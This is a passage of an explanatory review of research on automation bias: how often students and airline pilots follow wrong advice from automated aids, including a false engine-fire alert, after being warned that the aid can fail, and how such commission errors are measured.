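# How often operators follow wrong automated advice after being warned that the aid can fail

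## What a commission error is and what counts as a warning

Psychologists call it a commission error when a person acts on an automated aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. For example, a driver follows a satellite-navigation unit's instruction to turn left into a side street despite a no-entry sign in plain view. The driver probably knew that such units make mistakes. How far this general knowledge protects people matters in practice because hospitals, airlines, armed forces and public agencies often leave the final decision to a person, tell that person the software can be wrong, and rely on them to notice when it is.

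The navigation unit is a decision aid, a system that alerts a person to a problem, diagnoses it or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to the person. Automation bias is the tendency to use an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea in a 1996 book chapter on human decision makers and automated aids. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, dates the term to an experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, but the chapter is three years older.

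Automation bias can also lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. The same driver makes one if she speeds because the unit, which usually displays changes in the limit, did not show that it had dropped. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the terms "commission error" and "omission error" to cars, airliners and missile defences.

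The names "commission" and "omission" are a little misleading, because a commission error means following the aid's wrong advice, even if that means doing nothing. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated system and counted a commission error whenever a student left out a safe medicine because of a false alert. An explicit all-clear is harder to classify. Suppose software labels an X-ray "normal" and the radiologist agrees, missing a fracture. Goddard's glossary lists this as an omission error because it puts following "false negative advice" under that heading. But the radiologist accepted a wrong statement, which fits the definition of a commission error at least as well. A clearer omission error would be missing the fracture because software that normally marks suspicious spots marked none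 on this image.

Definitions also differ on what contrary information the person must have had. Goddard requires only that someone wrongly follows incorrect advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* requires that the clinician already have the contradicting information. Skitka's definition, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, falls between these two. The person follows the aid either without verifying its advice (checking it against available independent information before acting) or despite contrary indications. This definition is the most useful for judging warnings, because a warning to check can only help someone who has something to check against. Commission errors should therefore include cases where someone could have checked but didn't, and exclude cases where a doctor had no means of finding the mistake.

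### Counting the errors

Suppose an aid gives an operator 100 pieces of advice. Six are wrong, and she follows four of the six. Her commission error rate, the share of wrong advice that she followed, is 4 out of 6, or 67%. The same four errors make up 4% of all her decisions. The 67% measures how well she catches the aid's mistakes, while the 4% measures how often her work contains this kind of error. That second figure would rise or fall with the quality of the aid even if her behaviour never changed.

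The percentage of people who make at least one commission error equals the error rate per opportunity only when each participant receives a single piece of wrong advice. If ten operators each receive six pieces of wrong advice and each follows one, 100% of them have made a commission error, but the rate per opportunity is 17%.

None of this shows that the aid caused the errors, because people sometimes make the same mistakes without it. The baseline error rate is how often people make the same wrong decision on the same cases with no aid. If the operator would have made the same wrong decision on two of the six cases without the aid, her baseline is 33%, and subtracting it leaves 33 percentage points, half the original figure. Dividing her four errors by two gives a risk ratio of 2, which means wrong advice doubled her risk of error. Goddard pools several medical experiments using this ratio.

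Only some tasks allow a baseline measurement of how often people make the same error without the aid. Lyell and colleagues could take one because students sometimes leave out a safe medicine even with no alert on the screen, and each student worked through some scenarios without alerts. Skitka holds that no such comparison was possible in her simulated flight task. She scored a response as a commission error if it matched what the aid had directed, and without an aid there is no directive to match. One could still have counted how often unaided people pressed the same button at the same moment. But almost nobody would press it when a gauge is visibly in its normal range, so the missing baseline probably matters little in that task, though it matters much more in diagnosis.

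Researchers can also ask operators for an answer both before and after they see the advice. A negative consultation is a case where the advice changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Suppose the operator had already given the same wrong answer on two of the four occasions when she followed wrong advice. That leaves two negative consultations, or 2% of all her decisions. Goddard regards negative consultations as the clearest measure of automation bias, because the share of wrong advice followed can include people whose answers the advice did not change.

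Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, make the same criticism of much current research on AI advice. They sort decisions into eight patterns by whether the first judgment, the advice and the final decision were each right or wrong. A person who ends up agreeing with wrong advice may have abandoned a right answer or kept a wrong one, and the researchers associate only the first case with automation bias. They argue that measures ignoring the first judgment capture agreement with the advice but cannot show whether it influenced the decision.

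The invented operator therefore yields all of these figures:

| What the figure counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, per opportunity | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Wrong advice followed, per decision | 4 of 100 | 4% |
| Wrong advice followed, less the baseline | 4 of 6 minus 2 of 6 | 33 points |
| Negative consultations, per opportunity | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Negative consultations, per opportunity with a right first answer | 2 of 4 | 50% |
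| Negative consultations, per decision | 2 of 100 | 2% |

Subtracting the baseline and counting negative consultations both give two errors in this example, but the two methods can give different results. Wrong advice sometimes leads an operator to recheck a case, and she can then correct a first answer that was wrong. If the operator in this example had done so once, she would have finished with three errors on the six cases. Subtracting the baseline would then give one error, even though there were still two negative consultations.

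Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice also reduces the opportunity for automation bias. Automation bias is the use of an aid in place of one's own search for information, and this procedure makes people do much of that search first. It suits studies of doctors who form an opinion and then consult the software, but it suits studies of alarms much less well, since an alarm is often what starts the person thinking. A count of negative consultations is therefore good evidence that advice changed minds, but it probably underestimates how often people follow wrong advice when the advice comes first.

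Rates based on few opportunities are noisy. With six opportunities, a single decision changes the operator's rate by 17 percentage points. Campagner and colleagues object to rates that depend on the first answer partly because they rest on fewer cases, so their confidence intervals are usually wider. Dividing by all decisions avoids this problem but mixes the operator's behaviour with the aid's accuracy. The share of opportunities, alongside a baseline where one exists, is still the better measure of whether people catch an error when one occurs. Many studies do not provide a baseline. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, criticise the large discrepancies in how the literature reports the bias and the small number of studies that test it against a control condition.

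### Kinds of warning

A warning is any statement to the operator, before or during the task, that the aid can be wrong. Experimenters have warned participants in quite different ways.

The least demanding kind of warning is a general notice. Participants in Skitka's flight task were told that the aid was not completely reliable, that it could give faulty information or miss events, and that their other instruments were always accurate. They therefore had a rule for disagreements between the aid and a gauge, which was to trust the gauge. Someone told only that an aid sometimes fails has no such rule. A notice can also give the aid's reliability as a number, which the experimenter may express as 94% right or as 6% wrong.

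Some warnings contain as much reassurance as caution. Lyell and colleagues told their students that "alerts are highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and the instructional video showed the alerts working properly.

An order to verify goes further by prescribing an action. In Skitka's second study, one group was told that they could check the aid's directives against the map and gauges, and another was told that they had to. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive. The students in the prescribing experiment received a notice together with an order to always double-check with a drug reference built into the system and to follow the reference if it disagreed with an alert. Because everyone received both, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the notice from that of the order.

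A lesson about automation bias is more about people's errors than the machine's. Another of Skitka's groups learned that decision makers tend to over-rely on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them. Because this group was also instructed to verify every directive, the fair comparison is with the group that received only that instruction, not the group that was merely told it could check.

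Operators can also learn that an aid fails without being told, by encountering wrong outputs in training and finding out that they are wrong. Strictly, this falls outside the definition of a warning, but trainers use it for the same purpose, and it changes what the operator expects going into the first failure, which is the first wrong output after a run of correct ones. Experiencing a failure may affect people differently from being told about one, which is a reason to record the two separately.

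All of these leave the invented operator in much the same position. She knows that about six pieces of advice in 100 will be wrong, but not which ones. If she checks everything, the aid saves her little work, and Goddard notes that some critics doubt the usefulness of decision aids for this reason. Case-specific confidence is meant to help by signalling how likely the aid is to be right on the case at hand, rather than on average, so that she can focus on the doubtful cases. How useful this is depends on how accurate the signal is. A wrong answer with a high confidence score might well be harder to resist than one with no score.

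### Three questions to ask of every study

Experience with the task is separate from experience with the aid. A veteran pilot may be new to a particular display, while a student with a few hours' practice may know the display well but have never flown. Groups with intermediate experience are also common. The participants in the prescribing experiment were in the last two years of a medical degree and would typically have had training in safe prescribing, but they had not begun work as doctors, so neither "clinicians" nor "novices" describes them accurately.

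To judge whether participants were warned, we need to know exactly what they were told and when, since a sentence in the briefing is different from a prompt beside each piece of advice. It also helps to know whether participants took the warning in, because many people can sit through a briefing without retaining it. Skitka asked participants afterwards how accurate the aid and the other instruments had been, which gives some check on this.

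Measuring how many errors a warning prevents requires a comparison group that uses the same aid on the same cases without being warned that it can fail. A group with no aid can show only how many errors the aid adds. Skitka's first study and the prescribing experiment both include a no-aid condition, but neither includes participants who used the aid unwarned. If everyone was warned and many still followed wrong advice, the warning was not enough, but the error rate without it might have been the same or far higher. In Skitka's second study, all the groups heard that the aid was imperfect, so the design can test what an order or a lesson adds to a general notice, but not the effect of the notice itself.

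## The 1999 flight-task experiment

Skitka ran her simulated flight task with Kathleen Mosier and with Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center, and the three published the experiment in November 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* They mainly tested whether people miss more events when an aid monitors the instruments than when they do all the monitoring themselves. How people respond to wrong advice was a secondary question, and Skitka treated those results as descriptive. The secondary results bear most directly on warnings, because every participant with the aid had heard that it could be wrong and had an accurate gauge or map to check it against.

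### The task

Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit, one at a time. Each flew eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds on a desktop computer, using software that NASA Ames had written to imitate the monitoring and tracking work of an airline pilot. Half of the students had the aid.

The screen had four quadrants. In the top right, the participant used a joystick to keep a circle, representing her aircraft, lined up with a moving target. This task ran continuously and demanded the most constant attention. The bottom right showed a map on which a pink square, also her aircraft, moved past red and blue triangles. Each time it reached one, she pressed the red or the blue button to simulate radioing her position to a tower. The bottom left showed gauges whose pointers moved continuously but rarely left their normal range. If a pointer entered a red zone, she had ten seconds to press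 that gauge's button before the gauge returned to normal by itself. If three pointers entered at once, she had to press a separate reset button instead.

The aid's messages appeared in the top left, announcing events and recommending a response to each. Over the eight trials there were 100 events: 56 involving a single gauge, 22 involving three gauges and 22 on the map. The aid's message was correct for 88 of them. For six others it displayed nothing, which gave six opportunities for an omission error. For the remaining six it displayed a message that the gauges or the map contradicted. A wrong message might report a gauge in the red zone when its pointer was in the normal range, or name the wrong button when three gauges called for a reset.

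Skitka spread the failures evenly across the types of event. A participant made an omission error only if she pressed no button, since pressing even the wrong one showed that she had noticed something.

Checking a directive took very little effort. The gauges and the map were always on the same screen, so a participant only had to glance at another quadrant, which took attention away from the joystick for a moment.

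The general notice given to the aided participants described the aid as highly reliable but not infallible, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a magazine account that draws on an interview with Skitka. Both groups heard that the gauges were 100% reliable. The aided participants seem to have understood what they were told. Afterwards, all of them recalled that the gauges and other instruments were accurate. Three of the 40 said the aid was completely reliable, but they gave estimates above zero when Skitka asked how often it had failed, so she kept them in the analysis.

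### The errors and the aid's net benefit

Participants followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Skitka's percentages correspond to 39 of the 40 people in the aided group. Of those 39, ten followed two or fewer wrong directives, including one who followed none, while nine followed five and nine (23.1%) followed all six.

This spread is wider than chance would produce. If everyone had been 65% likely to follow each wrong directive, only about three of the 39 would have followed all six. Some people seem to have checked most of the time and others hardly at all, so the average doesn't describe either group well.

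Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not announce, while those without the aid missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced the same events on the same display, so the aid is by far the most likely cause of the difference. Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65% in both the discussion and the abstract, but 2.44 misses out of six leave an accuracy of 59%. The 65% appears to be the commission error rate, copied into the wrong place.

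Even so, people did better with the aid than without it. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. The totals break down as follows:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 with correct advice | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with wrong directives | 2.08 | 6.00 (inferred) | −3.92 |
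| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka does not report the unaided group's score on the six events with wrong directives. Her totals add up, to within rounding, if that score was six out of six, which also fits her view that nobody can make a commission error without an aid. That score is probably too high, because unaided participants got 18% of the 88 ordinary events wrong and may well have mishandled some of these six too, at least where three gauges really did call for a reset. If so, the aid's true advantage was slightly larger than five events in 100.

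The same figures give a rough idea of how often an aid would have to fail before people were better off without it. On average, each correct message added 0.13 of a right answer, while each missed event took away 0.38 and each wrong directive took away 0.65. If failures were split equally between the two kinds, the benefit would disappear once the aid failed on about 20 events in 100, assuming people kept behaving the same way. Skitka's aid failed on 12. This calculation gives every event the same weight, which is fair for coloured buttons in a laboratory. In an aircraft, following a single wrong directive might mean shutting down a healthy engine, so the benefit could disappear at a much lower failure rate.

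### What participants believed about the aid

Participants followed 65% of the wrong directives even though they underrated the aid and knew that the gauges were always right. When Skitka asked them after the last trial, they estimated on average that the aid had announced 81.35% of events and that 81.89% of its directives had been right. The true figure in both cases was 94%, so on average they thought the aid gave wrong directives about three times as often as it did.

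One weakness of the estimates is that participants gave them at the end of the session. Some may have trusted the aid more in the early trials and lowered their opinion after noticing its mistakes. But overestimating the aid seems unlikely to explain errors on this scale, since participants ended the session rating it far below its real performance.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) contrasts two explanations of automation bias from the research literature. The first is that people trust a system more than its reliability warrants. The second is that they use its output as a shortcut to save the effort of looking for information themselves. Skitka's reliability estimates are evidence against at least the simplest form of the overtrust explanation. They are compatible with the shortcut explanation, since people can take a shortcut they know to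 be imperfect.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they tracked the target with the joystick. They also rated the session as equally difficult and reported trying equally hard. These results make it less likely that people deliberately stopped checking the gauges to do better at tracking, the most demanding task.

Skitka also looked for attitudes that correlated with errors. The strongest correlation was 0.66 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one), between making commission errors and agreeing that the aid let participants "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Participants who agreed with this also made more omission errors (0.44). Those who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate also made more errors of both kinds (0.59 and 0.44).

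One possible explanation is that people treat the aid as a member of a team. Psychologists have long known that people put less effort into a task when they share it with others, and Aviation Today describes the same effect when the partner is a computer. However, the correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because someone who had spent an hour pressing whichever button the aid named could accurately describe that as off-loading responsibility. Her answer might then describe what she did without explaining why. The belief that the aid improved accuracy was also correct on average.

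The results on perceived reliability are harder to use because Skitka's text and table contradict each other. She writes that the participants who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. In her table, people who estimated a larger share of wrong directives, and so thought the aid less reliable, made fewer commission errors (−0.44) and fewer omission errors (−0.35).

The table is more likely to be right than the text. Skitka asked how often the aid failed, so a high answer meant a low opinion of the aid, and this reversal would have been easy to overlook when writing up. The table's version also fits the other correlations, whereas the text's version led Skitka to call the picture "somewhat contradictory". Distrust of the aid may therefore have offered some protection. But checking the gauges could also have caused the distrust, since people who checked would have caught more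 wrong directives and so remembered more of them.

### Not looking, or looking and discounting

A participant who follows a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauge, or may have seen that it conflicted with the directive and believed the aid anyway. Button presses do not show which happened. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first case weak automation bias, which they regard as closer to negligence, and the second strong automation bias, which they regard as undue deference to a machine. A warning that reminds people to check the gauge can help those who do not look at it, but offers little to those who have seen the conflict and still believe the aid.

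Skitka tried to settle the question with three written scenarios, each given to a new group of students. In every scenario a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and the students read what both showed and then how reliable each was. Skitka reasoned that if people discount gauges in favour of computers, the students should still prefer the computer. If the errors in the flight task came from not looking at the gauges, the preference should disappear, because the students were given both readings.

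In the aircraft version, 70 students imagined hearing a bang, smelling smoke and finding the aircraft hard to handle. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student made 18 choices, one for every combination of the computer's reliability (90%, 80% or 50%), the gauges' reliability (the same three values) and the distance to the nearest airport (near or far). Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Because the combinations were balanced, a student who favoured neither source would average zero.

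The average across all students was 0.01. When either source was more reliable than the other, the great majority of students followed it, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

Individual scores, however, clustered around +0.33 and −0.33 rather than zero, which Skitka takes as a sign that some people systematically favour computers and others gauges. A milder interpretation is possible, because the two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. A student who otherwise always followed the more reliable source would score +0.33 (6/18) by siding with the computer in all six ties, or −0.33 by siding with the gauges. Such a preference does no harm, since neither answer to a tie is better than the other.

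In the other two scenarios, one source called for action and the other implied that nothing was wrong. Sixty-nine students imagined driving home in a new car. For half of them, the car's computer reported no oil pressure and recommended stopping at once, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges indicated the problem and the computer found none. In the nuclear scenario, 61 students played a shift supervisor deciding whether to shut down a reactor, with the same reversal between groups. Again, the students showed no overall preference for the computer, with averages of −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor.

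Students showed a marked preference for action that these averages don't reflect. In the reactor scenario, they favoured the computer when it recommended a shutdown (0.36) and the gauges when those indicated one (−0.38). They therefore chose the source that called for action a little over two-thirds of the time, and the two preferences cancelled out in the average. They favoured a shutdown most strongly when failing to act might release radioactivity. Students in the car scenario also favoured the source that called for stopping, chiefly when they imagined being in a safe neighbourhood, where pulling over carried little danger.

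The aid always directed participants to press something, while a gauge in its normal range meant they should do nothing. As Skitka recognises, some of the 65% error rate may therefore reflect a readiness to act on any signal of trouble, whether or not it comes from a computer. That readiness cannot fully explain the errors where the aid named the wrong button for a real event, because the right response also involved pressing a button. Skitka does not give separate error rates for the different kinds of wrong directive, so how much this readiness contributed is unknown.

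She concluded that people in the flight task mostly failed to check, rather than checking and then discounting what they saw. She found this encouraging because she thought better displays and training might get people to check, whereas an ingrained habit of discounting would be very difficult to correct.

The inference is reasonable but indirect. The students reading scenarios had no joystick to control and no ten-second limit. Each question also showed the reliability figures side by side, which encourages people to compare them and pick the larger. Someone could do that on paper and still defer to the aid's message during a busy simulated flight.

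The scenarios also could not test whether people look at the contrary evidence without taking it in. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, traced the checks of 11 engineering students who followed wrong advice in a simulated life-support task. Six had not checked everything they needed to, four had opened all the relevant readings but could not correctly recall them, and one knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. The sample is small, but knowingly overriding contrary evidence was rare, which supports Skitka on the point most important to her argument. The result also suggests that some people who seem not to have checked did check, but inattentively.

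### Students, all of them warned

The participants were undergraduates earning course credit. They were new to both the task and the aid, had two five-minute practice trials, and had little at stake. Indifference is unlikely to fully explain the aided group's errors, because the unaided group, recruited in the same way and with the same incentives, missed only 3% of the events that the aided group missed 41% of the time. The experiments with airline pilots address whether training and professional responsibility would have made a difference.

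The aid also failed about once every five or six minutes, far more often than anyone would tolerate in a cockpit. Participants therefore had repeated chances to discover that the warning was justified, but nine of them followed all six wrong directives. They may not have noticed their mistakes if they did not check the directives, because the only feedback Skitka mentions came after the practice trials. Skitka also does not report whether errors became less common during the session. The 65% averages first and later failures, so the rate at the first failure could have been higher.

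A larger gap is that the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so it can only set an upper limit on how much the warning reduced errors. That limit is 35 percentage points, the reduction if unwarned students would have followed every wrong directive. The experiment does show that people can still make many errors after a clear warning, even when they remember it and can check the aid's advice at a glance.

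## Airline pilots and the false engine-fire warning

Professional pilots have the training and responsibility that Skitka's undergraduates lacked, and researchers had begun testing them some years earlier. In the first relevant study, *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) used a simulated flight with an engine shutdown to compare the traditional paper checklist with two electronic versions. Checklists give the steps that a crew works through when something goes wrong. Electronic checklists keep track of skipped items, and some also sense the state of the aircraft's systems.

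According to Aviation Today, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment. Neither the magazine nor the study's abstract gives the number of crews, and groups of only four could produce both percentages. Aviation Today says only that crews shut down "an engine", while some summaries say it was the wrong engine. The researchers' concern about "dangerous operational errors" suggests that they considered the shutdowns mistaken.

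The researchers thought an electronic checklist could encourage crews to rely on its description of the aircraft's condition instead of checking the systems themselves. They had the same worry about crews who performed the steps from memory. Both methods made the procedure more automatic and discouraged crews from gathering information, so well-rehearsed routines may be part of the problem, with or without a computer.

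### The 1998 experiment

In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, who had led the checklist study, published an experiment with Linda Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick in which the alert was definitely false. The participants were professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. They flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400.

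The aid was the engine indicating and crew-alerting system (EICAS), which monitors the engines and displays a message when a reading goes out of limits. During the flight, it displayed a false engine-fire message. The engine was working normally, and no other cockpit indicator supported the message. As the pilots prepared for the flight, the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

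Every pilot shut down the engine, according to *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), a NASA review of cockpit automation. Aviation Today reports that "virtually all" did. The commission error rate was therefore at or near 100%, well above the 65% in the student experiment.

In a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had also heard a reminder of the other indicators that same day, but they did not apply this rule when the alert came. Ignorance of the right procedure is therefore unlikely to explain their errors.

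The reminder told pilots where else to look for evidence of a fire, but Aviation Today does not mention anyone telling them that the aid itself could be wrong, as Skitka told her students. So the 1998 result is strong evidence that experienced people can follow wrong advice when they know how to check it, but weaker evidence about what happens after a warning. It also can't show whether the reminder helped, because no comparison group went without it.

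The automation also failed to alert the pilots to some events during the flights. The pilots missed about 55% of these, compared with 41% for the students. The tasks were too different to show that pilots are less vigilant than undergraduates, but the results give no sign that professional experience removes the problem.

### Phantom memory

When the pilots later described how they had reached their decision, 67% remembered at least one cue confirming the fire, although the simulator had shown none. The researchers called this phantom memory. Pilots cited these imagined cues to justify shutting down the engine.

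Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, attributes the effect to expectation. A pilot who knows what an engine fire looks like expects other signs to accompany the alert, and may see the whole familiar pattern when only one part of it is there. She argues that experience can therefore work against a pilot in an electronic cockpit. Her explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test novices in the same situation, so it can't show that experienced pilots are more prone to the effect.

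The timing of the mistake is also uncertain. A pilot may have glanced at the other indicators during the flight and wrongly taken them as confirmation. Or he may never have looked, and afterwards assumed what they must have shown.

People can look at a display without taking it in, as some of the engineering students in Manzey's life-support task did. The 2017 review by Mosier and colleagues cites eye-tracking research in which pilots often failed to grasp a change in the autopilot's mode even when they had looked directly at its indicator. That research does not show where the pilots in the fire experiment looked, but it makes it plausible that some of them checked and still missed the contradiction.

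Phantom memory also makes accident and incident records less reliable. A crew that shuts down a healthy engine might honestly report that several instruments had indicated a fire. Unless investigators can check that account against recorded data, they may conclude that the crew responded reasonably to a set of faulty sensors, when the crew had followed a single false message.

### Two pilots instead of one

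Airliners normally carry two pilots, who are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. In *Air Crews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier and Skitka, this time with Melisa Dunbar and Lori McDonnell, therefore tested professional crews as well as pilots flying alone. They included the false engine fire and tried both a lesson about automation bias and display prompts to verify automated information as possible remedies.

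The bias persisted in two-pilot crews, as it had in people working alone. Neither the lesson nor the prompts had a detectable effect, although a lesson did reduce commission errors in a similar study of students by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Pilots' performance on a control leg of the flight predicted their later performance better than whether they had received the lesson or the prompts. This suggests that some pilots habitually check more than others, and that a short intervention does little to change the habit.

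Pilots again remembered signs of fire that had not been there, even with a colleague beside them who had seen the same displays. Two crews, however, left the engine running, and according to the 2017 review, they knew and reported that no other indicator showed a fire. These exceptions show that the task was possible, but they do not yield an error rate because the review does not give the number of crews that faced the alert.

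Evidence from the two crews also supports Mosier's account of phantom memory. If pilots had generally noticed that the other indicators were normal and shut down the engine as a precaution, we would expect many of them to report that other signs of fire were absent. Instead, many of them falsely remembered such signs, and the two crews who noticed that the signs were absent kept the engine available. Two crews are too few to settle the matter, and a crew that had decided to leave the engine running would have had a reason to remember their absence clearly.

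### What one false alert per pilot can show

Each pilot in the 1998 experiment received one false fire message, so the percentage of pilots who made the error is also the error rate per opportunity. As in Skitka's flight task, the missing baseline matters little here.

A unanimous result is informative even in a fairly small group. If the true error rate were 80%, a group of 20 pilots would all make the error only about 1% of the time. The rate for pilots like these, given this alert in this simulator, was almost certainly very high.

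It is much less clear how far the result extends to other alerts. Testing more pilots with the same message would give a more precise figure for that message, but would not show how often pilots follow a false hydraulic warning or a poor rerouting suggestion. An engine-fire warning is among the most urgent messages a pilot can receive. Engine fires are also a standard emergency in simulator training, where the fire is usually meant to be real, so pilots may have taken the message as the start of a familiar exercise. The simulator reproduced only part of the flying task, and a mistaken shutdown had no real consequences.

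The experiment included only one false alert, so it also can't show whether pilots learn from the first failure. A pilot who discovered that the fire message was false might check the next one carefully, or might keep trusting the system because such failures are rare. All the pilots made the same error on this one alert, so their results can't show who is more careful the way the spread of errors among Skitka's students did.

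### Whether shutting down the engine was reasonable

One objection to counting these shutdowns as errors is that they may have been sensible precautions. Fire is dangerous and an airliner can fly with one engine off, so a pilot might reasonably accept many needless shutdowns to avoid leaving one burning engine running.

Whether a pilot should shut down the engine depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be and how likely a real fire is. If *p* is the probability of a real fire, *L* the harm from leaving a burning engine running and *C* the harm from shutting down a healthy one, shutting down is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If leaving a burning engine running is 20 times as harmful as shutting down a healthy one, the pilot should shut down the engine whenever the chance of a real fire is above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

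The other five indicators affect that chance a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all five are normal in 1% of real fires and in every false alert. If half of all fire alerts are real, five normal indicators reduce the chance of a fire from 50% to about 1%, and the pilot should leave the engine running. But if 99% of alerts are real, they reduce it from 99% to only about 50%, and shutting down is the better choice.

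A pilot who strongly trusted the alert could therefore defend the shutdown even after a careful check. Pilots have reason to trust alerts, because cockpit systems are very reliable and policy may require pilots to put the automation ahead of other information for some urgent alerts, such as those for terrain and nearby aircraft.

Delay can also be dangerous when the fire is real. In September 2007 an engine caught fire on American Airlines flight 1400 as it climbed away from St. Louis. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew's delay in completing critical steps, such as shutting off fuel to the burning engine, contributed to the failure of other systems. The crew lost this time by interrupting the checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that the aircraft was returning, and not by cross-checking a fire alert. The accident therefore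 supports acting promptly once a fire is established more strongly than it supports skipping a brief look at the other indicators.

The pilots' own accounts are the main problem for the argument that they shut down the engine as a precaution. They said afterwards that it would be safer not to shut down an engine on the message alone, and 67% remembered confirming cues that did not exist. If they had knowingly acted on weak evidence because the stakes were high, they would not have needed those cues to explain the decision. The argument fits the remaining third better, since they reported no imaginary cues, although some of them may not have checked for any.

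Pilots have also followed poor advice in less urgent situations. In a 1994 study of a computerised flight-planning tool, described in the 2017 review, an early suggestion from the computer biased pilots towards its plan even when the plan was poor. In a 2015 study, airline pilots under high workload tended to choose the system's top-ranked plan although information was missing and a better plan was available. The preference for action that Skitka found in her written scenarios may have raised the error rate for the engine fire, but it can't explain these results, because choosing a route does not involve the same fear of inaction.

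Pilots probably check less well under time pressure. Mosier describes a later experiment in which pilots who met conflicting information generally checked more and took longer to reach a diagnosis. When they had to decide quickly, they searched significantly less thoroughly and their diagnoses were less accurate. Pilots can evidently respond to a contradiction once they notice it, but they have less time to notice one when an alert requires immediate action.

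### Pilots who felt accountable

The 1998 experiment also tested whether pilots would check the automation more if they expected to answer for their performance. Varying how accountable the pilots were made no significant difference. In a later analysis of the pilots' own reports, however, those who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors.

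According to the 2017 review, every pilot shut down the engine. If so, that includes the pilots who felt accountable, and their lower error count must have come from the other events in the flights, chiefly the failures that the automation did not announce. Feeling accountable may have helped pilots notice those failures, but it did not stop them from shutting down the engine after the false fire alert.

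*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier conference abstract, reports the same association among students and commercial pilots. In both groups, those who saw themselves as accountable verified the automation more often and made fewer errors. The pilot results appear to come from the experiment published in 1998, so they should not count as a second confirmation among pilots. The student results do make it less likely that the association arose by chance.

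It is unclear whether accountability causes pilots to check more. Conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, without either causing the other. Pilots might also have described themselves as more accountable because they had just caught several problems. One possible explanation for the failed manipulation is that professional pilots already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instructions add little.

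The 2017 review suggests basing training against automation bias on accountability, citing research in which people who had to justify their decisions searched for information more carefully. The idea is reasonable to test, but for pilots the supporting evidence is a correlation that researchers found after the fact. Their direct attempt to make pilots more accountable had no significant effect on errors.

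## Orders to verify, lessons about the bias, second crew members and accountability

Besides making people answer for their performance, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues tried three other remedies: ordering people to check the aid, teaching them about automation bias, and having a second person watch the same instruments. They tested these three on students in two experiments, both published in 2000.

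### The crew experiment

The first experiment used the simulated flight task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They flew four flights instead of eight, but the aid again gave six wrong directives and missed six events. Skitka again told everyone that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map could not, and stressed that their job was to respond accurately.

In each pair, one student chosen at random acted as pilot, tracked the target with the joystick and pressed all the buttons. Each crew therefore produced a single score, whether it had one member or two. The other student acted as co-pilot and helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems that stood in for navigation and radio work.

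Skitka allowed one group of crews to check the aid's directives, ordered a second group to check them, and gave a third group both the order and the lesson on automation bias. Half of the crews also saw the "Verify" prompt.

| Instruction | Mean commission errors out of 6 | Commission error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| Must verify, plus the lesson | 2.59 | 43% |

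The 64% in the first group is almost identical to the 65% in the 1999 experiment, where participants received much the same instructions, so the earlier figure is unlikely to have been a fluke.

### How much the lesson helped

Skitka concluded that the lesson reduced commission errors but the order to verify did not. She reports that the group given the lesson made significantly fewer errors than either of the other two groups. Her means and standard deviations support a weaker conclusion.

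The test she used, an analysis of variance, compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The ratio of the two is called *F*, and a large *F* means that the groups differ by more than chance would usually produce. Skitka gives an *F* of 12.80. The standard deviations within her three groups were 1.61, 2.12 and 1.72, so the average variance within groups was about 3.35. With 32 crews in each group, the variance between groups comes to about 12.6, which gives:

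*F* = 12.6 / 3.35 ≈ 3.8

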